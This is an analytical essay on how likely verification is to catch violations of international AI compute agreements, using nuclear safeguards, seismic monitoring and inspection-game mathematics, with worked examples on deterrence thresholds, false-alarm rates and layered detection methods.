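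Listner, Canty and colleagues tried to supply the missing figures in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. They explain that people had thought this impossible because a hidden plant could be anywhere in a country, evidence of secret imports could be anywhere in the world, and nobody knows in advance which clue will matter. But without a probability of finding hidden sites, the IAEA can't justify how it divides its budget between searching for them and inspecting declared sites, where it can calculate what more inspection achieves.

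Listner and colleagues' method starts with a map of every route by which a state could obtain bomb material, including secret imports and hidden plants. Experts rate each step by difficulty, time and cost. The chance that a whole route goes unnoticed is the product of the chances for its steps. For example, if a route has two hidden steps and each has a 60% chance of escaping detection, the whole route has a 36% chance. The calculation is simple but requires an estimate for each step, and Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to make one.

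The easiest way to estimate the detection probability at hidden sites is by analogy with declared ones. The full set of safeguards misses about 10% of diversions at declared sites, so one could assume the same for hidden sites when the IAEA uses every method it has. With half of the methods, detection would fall from 90% to 45%. Listner and colleagues concede that hardly anyone could validate these figures. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25% for diverted chips is a more cautious analogy, because it is based on crimes that people try to hide.

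Another approach uses Bayes' theorem to combine clues, and raises an alarm when the probability of a hidden plant exceeds some level, such as 50%. Suppose a certain clue turns up in 60% of cases when there is a hidden plant and in 5% when there is none. If the analyst starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden plant, the clue raises it to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

and triggers the alarm. If the analyst starts at 1%, the same clue raises it to only 11%, and nothing happens. The detection probability is therefore 60% for the first analyst and zero for the second, although both have the same evidence. To avoid discrimination, the IAEA would have to start from the same suspicion of every state, which Listner and colleagues admit is hardly realistic.

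One could also estimate the miss rate from past cases by dividing the undetected violations by all violations. Listner and colleagues worry mainly that there are too few cases. If inspectors had missed one of four known violations, the estimated miss rate would be 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. A more basic problem is that nobody can count violations that are still secret.

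The last suggestion is to treat the search as a process with five stages: planning, collecting information, processing it, analysing it and passing on the results. If each stage has an independent 10% chance of losing the evidence, the process misses 41% of violations (1 − 0.9^5). Reducing that to 10% would require cutting the chance of loss at each stage to about 2%. This method shows where improvement would help most, but somebody still has to estimate the errors at each stage.

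Listner and colleagues present all four as starting points for discussion. The IAEA seems to have taken a different approach. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, infers from the agency's presentations that its targets for this work would set how often staff carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, visits in the field. Arno uses several fictional states to illustrate how planners might choose those frequencies.

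Such a target measures effort. The IAEA can show that its analysts studied a country's satellite images four times in a year, but not how likely they were to spot a hidden plant. Shavit could convert a number of chip checks into a 90% detection probability because inspectors would draw the chips at random from a complete list. There is no list of hidden sites, so the IAEA cannot do the same calculation for them. Its chance of finding a violation also depends partly on what intelligence services know and choose to share. Carlson and colleagues say that information from member states was very important in most, if not all, of the cases in which the agency has found one.

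### Testing before the treaty

Seismologists, by contrast, began studying verification before governments were negotiating the comprehensive test ban that eventually followed. In 1976, 13 years after the dispute over the number of inspections, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect underground nuclear tests. The group ran three large international trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. In the first, countries mainly exchanged basic measurements of seismic signals. By the third, they were running a prototype of a global monitoring system, with a data center that processed recordings from stations around the world.

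Earthquakes gave the group an advantage that compute researchers only partly share. They provide thousands of test signals a year, so seismologists can measure how well a network detects and locates events without test explosions. Seismologists commonly describe a network by the smallest magnitude it has a 90% chance of detecting at several stations. Permitted training runs could provide similar test signals for compute monitors, but neither earthquakes nor honest training runs show how well a monitor detects activity that someone has tried to disguise.

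Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, after two decades of this work. Good measurements had helped them design the monitoring system. The treaty lists the system's stations and their locations, but sets no required detection probability.

### What came first, and what compute lacks

The two histories suggest that setting a target does not depend on mature measurements. The United States proposed percentages for nuclear material that it knew inspectors could not achieve, while seismologists had measured performance for years and the test ban treaty still contained no target. The IAEA's numbers could come after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they required a definite account of how a state would cheat. SAGSI's time limits assumed that the state had every other part of its bomb ready and would take material from a site the inspectors already knew.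 The IAEA had no such numbers for hidden plants, where there was no equally definite account.

That makes the nuclear precedent encouraging for declared data centers and discouraging for hidden ones. Even at declared sites, compute differs from plutonium in ways that affect detection probabilities. The IAEA said in 1983 that governments had chosen nuclear material for safeguards partly because inspectors could detect it easily and measure it accurately, and because in the early years it was scarce and confined to a few countries. Millions of AI chips, by contrast, are already in use around the world.

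SAGSI could also use nuclear physics to set the size of violation that inspections should detect. Experts agree that a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, though they disagree about whether it is 8 kg or much less. The IAEA has used 8 kg since the 1970s. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for dangerous AI, so a compute threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

Large computing sites would pose the same problem as large nuclear plants. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 H100s could leave only 0.08% of a year's work unexplained. A measurement uncertainty of 1%, like the IAEA's, would be more than ten times that limit. Plutonium taken in March is also still missing when inspectors count in December, whereas a forbidden run leaves no trace on a chip unless something records it.

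The IAEA was also an existing organisation that could appoint an advisory group and use its answer. No such organisation exists for compute, but the seismologists began their work before there was a comprehensive test ban. Before they agree on any limits, the United States and China could likewise nominate experts to propose provisional targets for declared sites.

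## How much detection an agreement needs

Experts who set a detection target have to decide what risk of discovery would deter a government from cheating. The missing detection probabilities would matter a great deal if that risk were 99%, but hardly at all if it were 20%, because even mediocre monitoring would then be enough.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if others catch it. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings it (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. The state does better by complying once

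p > G / (G + L)

Inspectors need to catch more than 50% of violations if the gain and loss are equal, more than 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and more than 10% if the loss is nine times the gain.

Mathematicians call such situations inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on somebody who may want to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists applications to arms control, tax audits, fare dodging and pollution. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, dates the first studies to the early 1960s, when the test ban talks were stuck on whether to allow three inspections or seven. Three prominent game theorists worked on how best to use a fixed quota of inspections, since an inspector who uses one visit on a suspicious tremor has fewer left to deter the next violation.

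In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the condition for arms control and an equivalent one for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fare were €3 and the fine €60, passengers would no longer save money on average by dodging the fare once inspectors checked 5% of them, because the average fine per dodged trip would then be €3, the same as the fare.

### What the condition leaves out

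Deterrence depends on the cheater's own estimate of p, which can differ from the inspector's. Avenhaus reports that Munich's real figures roughly fitted the formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half their cost in fines. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before they can check any tickets. Similarly, a state that has rehearsed on its own chips may know which disguise a monitor usually misses. It could also underrate a monitor and cheat even though inspectors will probably catch it.

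The formula also assumes that discovery removes the gain. A state that has finished a forbidden training run can copy the model before anyone acts, so it keeps G even if it is caught and suffers the loss L. Cheating is then worth G − p × L, and deterrence requires p > G / L. If G equals L, even certain detection only makes the state indifferent, and if G is larger, no detection probability is high enough to deter it.

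Avenhaus calculates how much earlier detection reduces the penalty needed to deter a violation when the gain builds up steadily. If a plant's only inspection is a thorough one at the end of the year, which always finds a violation, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain. A perfect extra inspection in mid-year halves the penalty needed, while an extra inspection that catches only half of violations reduces it to two-thirds of a year's gain. If the state can't observe when the perfect extra inspection happens, the penalty needed falls to 37% of a year's gain. These figures don't account for false alarms, and AI training may not fit the model well, because a half-trained model could be worth little and a finished one a lot. An inspection the day before a training run ends might therefore achieve far more than one the day after.

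Detection doesn't guarantee punishment. No court can impose a penalty on a nuclear power, and *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) examines what keeps an agreement going without a third party to enforce it. If other governments punish only half the violations they detect, a 90% chance of detection deters no better than a 45% chance would if punishment always followed.

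Finally, the inspecting government rarely knows how tempted the other side is to cheat. O'Neill and Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, both allow for this. In one of O'Neill's examples, an indicator signals guilt in 30% of violations and 20% of honest cases, and the state cheats with a probability of 53%. A better indicator, with rates of 76% and 10%, cuts that probability to 12%. Better detection deters more states, but those tempted enough would still take the risk.

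### What false alarms do to the inspector

A state that complies can still set off an alarm. If that costs it f and happens with probability α, Avenhaus shows that the condition becomes

p > (G + α × f) / (G + L)

When G and L are both 10, f is 5 and α is 5%, the detection needed rises only from 50% to 51.25%. The inspector has a bigger problem. If the state always complies, every alarm is false, so inspecting brings nothing but trouble and the inspector would rather stop. The state would then start cheating. In Avenhaus's model, the two sides settle at a point where the inspector sometimes doesn't inspect and the state sometimes cheats, with probability

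1 / (1 + (B / e) × (p / α))

Here B is how much better off the inspector is for catching a violation than for missing it, and e is how much worse off a false alarm leaves the inspector. With a 90% detection rate, a 5% false-alarm rate and B ten times e, the state cheats about 0.6% of the time. If e equals B, it cheats 5% of the time.

Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to commit to inspecting every time and to credibly announce a false alarm rate in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this leadership. The inspector chooses the rate at which cheating just stops benefiting the state, and the state complies.

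The false alarm rate depends on the instrument. In the earlier example, the instrument's scores average 50 for permitted work and 80 for forbidden training, with a standard deviation of 10. If we ignore the small correction for f, the deterrence condition determines the alarm threshold, which determines the false alarm rate.

| Gain from cheating compared with loss | Detection needed | False alarm rate per test |
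|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.13% |
| 3 times | 75% | 1% |
| 9 times | 90% | 4.3% |
| 99 times | 99% | 25% |

A government that can tolerate no more than 1% false alarms can use this instrument to deter a state that would gain up to three times what it stands to lose. To deter a more strongly tempted state, the government has to accept more false alarms or get a better instrument.

O'Neill doubts that such a commitment is credible. The inspector would sometimes have to accuse a state it believes to be innocent, which no sensible government would do unless forced to. A treaty could address this by making a follow-up inspection automatic after every alarm, so that no one has to believe the accusation for the inspection to happen.

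### Six methods that each catch 40%

Proposals often combine several imperfect methods, an approach Wasil and colleagues call a "Swiss cheese" model. How well the combination works depends on whether the methods miss the same violations.

If six methods each catch 40% of violations and fail independently, all six miss a violation with probability 0.6^6, or about 5%, so together they catch about 95%. If they all fail in the same cases, together they catch only 40%, the same as one method alone. A 40% chance of detection deters cheating only if the gain from going undetected is less than two-thirds of the loss from being caught, while a 95% chance deters it even when the gain is nearly 20 times the loss.

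False alarms add up as well. If six independent methods each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. Inspectors can reduce that chance by waiting for several methods to agree, but then they catch fewer violations.

| Alarms needed for an accusation | Violations caught | Honest states accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 95% | 26% |
| 2 of 6 | 77% | 3.3% |
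| 3 of 6 | 46% | 0.2% |

The table assumes that the methods are fully independent. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the cheater has a plan that defeats all six methods, and that each method still catches 40% of violations overall. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, the six together catch 70% of violations. If the chance of such a plan is 50%, they catch 50%, and adding a seventh method that the plan also defeats would not help.

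Putting a data center inside a power plant, an evasion technique that Wasil and colleagues list, might defeat both electricity monitoring and satellite analysis. Some of the detection methods they suggest pairing work in sequence, so their probabilities of success multiply. For instance, a whistleblower's report could trigger an on-site inspection. If 40% of violations are reported and inspections confirm 90% of those, the pair catches 36%, which is lower than either rate. However, such sequences filter out false alarms.

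In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers, each meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer groups methods with similar assumptions and weaknesses, so there is good reason to expect different layers to fail from different causes, but this grouping does not measure how often they fail together. There was little to measure, because many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been stress-tested.

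Their own analysis also identifies weaknesses that several layers share. All the technical methods need secure hardware and software, from the chip's design to the verifier's programs. A small group of carefully vetted and closely watched accomplices could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and some kinds of spying. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the six would amount to two independent methods and catch 64% of violations (1 − 0.6²).

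There is a strong argument in the other direction. Baker and colleagues point out that defeating a technical layer takes people, such as engineers who find a flaw in a chip or technicians who tamper with it. If each accomplice has a 1% chance of giving the project away, 50 of them would have a 39% chance of exposing it. If fooling the sensors takes another 50, that chance rises to 63%. Evading one layer would then make detection by another more likely, so multiplying the layers' separate chances of missing the project would underestimate the combined chance of detection.

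This effect weakens if AI takes over the engineers' work. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They expect automation to reduce such numbers, though some people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centers.

Both papers recommend that teams try to break verification systems. Testing each method separately can't show whether the methods fail independently, so a team would have to try to hide the same violation from several methods at once, and testers would have to record which ones failed together.

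### Would states simply cheat?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team proposed the draft treaty with a training ban at 10^24 FLOP, has replied to the objection that states would sign such an agreement and then cheat. Its answer is to combine verification that gives high confidence in compliance with punishment harsh enough to deter cheating.

MIRI expects monitoring to locate the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. One team member guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, but says nobody knows. That number should fall as chips wear out. MIRI would also monitor research, possibly by placing auditors inside AI companies, much as every US nuclear power plant has two government inspectors on site. It guesses that progress in frontier algorithms would drop to about a third of its current rate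 if the top 500 researchers stopped, so inspectors could concentrate on a fairly small group. It says it has not yet settled how to define forbidden research or check for it.

MIRI argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop it. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could end with destroying a violator's AI infrastructure. If monitoring proved inadequate, governments would spend billions improving it or demand more intrusive access.

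MIRI gives no detection probability or false alarm rate. O'Neill reports that in 1979 Harold Brown described an intelligence scale on which "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation and "low" confidence meant 10% to 50%. MIRI does not say whether it has a similar standard in mind.

The reply can still work without a number if the loss is large enough. When the loss is 99 times the gain, a 1% chance of detection is enough, and even very poor monitoring would probably provide that. Limiting the number of hidden chips also helps, because it reduces a cheat's expected gain. Suppose success would be worth nine times the loss from discovery. If the project is sure to succeed unless inspectors find it, deterrence requires a 90% chance of detection. If the project has only a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is 0.9 times the loss, and the required chance of detection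 falls to 47%. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on similar reasoning.

However, the reply is weakest for the governments most likely to cheat. A leader who shares MIRI's fears has little to gain from a secret superintelligence project, but one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may see a chance of lasting military superiority, so G could be huge. That leader may also doubt that anyone would bomb the data centers of a nuclear power. If the threatened loss is 99 times the gain but the leader sees only a 1% chance that others would follow through, the expected loss after detection is about equal to the gain. Deterrence then requires about a 50% chance of detection, even if discovery always ends the project.

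Harsh punishment also makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose others punish a falsely accused state as severely as a guilty one, so that f equals L. With a loss 99 times the gain and a 5% false alarm rate, the necessary detection probability is still only about 6%. But an honest state's expected loss from false alarms is almost five times what it could gain by cheating, and it would refuse to join unless the agreement were worth more to it than that loss. MIRI would require a suspected state to prove its innocence to its accuser's satisfaction, so the accuser alone would determine the false alarm rate.

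MIRI also discusses a supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to find out what a covert project could achieve. The results would help governments estimate G, but MIRI takes no firm position on the idea because the shadow project could itself create something dangerous.

### Rough odds of detection, agreed odds of false alarm

For deterrence alone, rough confidence is often enough. The chance of detection only has to exceed some minimum, so a government doesn't need to know by how much. If a 20% chance would deter a rival and estimates of the true figure range from 40% to 90%, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the conclusion. A covert project may also have to stay hidden for years, and an independent 20% chance of discovery each year adds up to 67% over five years. This argument fails when the range of estimates includes the minimum,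 as it could for hidden sites, or when the violation takes only days.

False-alarm rates need more precision because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as deterrence improves. In O'Neill's example, the better indicator made cheating much rarer, but it also lowered the probability that a state had cheated, given a guilty signal, from 63% to 50%. A government that treated every such signal as proof would be wrong half the time.

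One false accusation between rivals could end the agreement. Suppose six independent methods each test a state once a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If any alarm leads to an accusation, the chance of ten years without a false accusation is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Requiring two alarms in the same year raises it to 72%, and requiring three raises it to 98%. Choosing sensibly among these rules requires knowing each method's false alarm rate.

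Stating the false-alarm rate also lets both sides know how many alarms to expect from an honest state. If they agree to expect about two a year, two alarms would call only for routine checks, whereas seven or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 220. Without an agreed rate, a suspicious government could treat two alarms as evidence of cheating, and a government that was cheating could dismiss seven as noise.

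Fewer false alarms can benefit both sides even if deterrence weakens somewhat. In another of O'Neill's examples, a better indicator cuts the rate of false accusations from 24% to 10%. The inspector becomes more cautious about accusing, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both the inspector and the inspected state still prefer the new indicator.

Outside AI, *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) gives both numbers for its plan to find nuclear warheads on satellites: it aims for a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead in a whole constellation, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. At most about ten false positives would result, and each would lead to a second inspection from closer range or with a higher radiation dose. A similar second stage would help verify compute agreements. If any of the six methods could trigger a follow-up that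 confirmed 90% of real violations and cleared 99% of honest states, inspectors would catch 86% of violations and accuse an honest state 0.3% of the time.

However, a cheat can exploit a fixed limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) treats the monitoring of naval reactors as a game with false positives capped at 5%. The host country can choose distances that force inspectors to raise their alarm threshold to stay under the cap, which lowers the detection probability. The inspectors therefore look for a detection probability that holds whatever the host does.

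A data center's operator could try the same thing by making permitted work look more like training. If the average score for permitted work rose from 50 to 60 on the instrument described above, inspectors would have to raise their threshold from 70 to 80 to keep false alarms at 2.3%. Their chance of detecting forbidden training would fall from 84% to 50%. An agreement that caps false alarms would also need rules on how much operators may change their permitted work.
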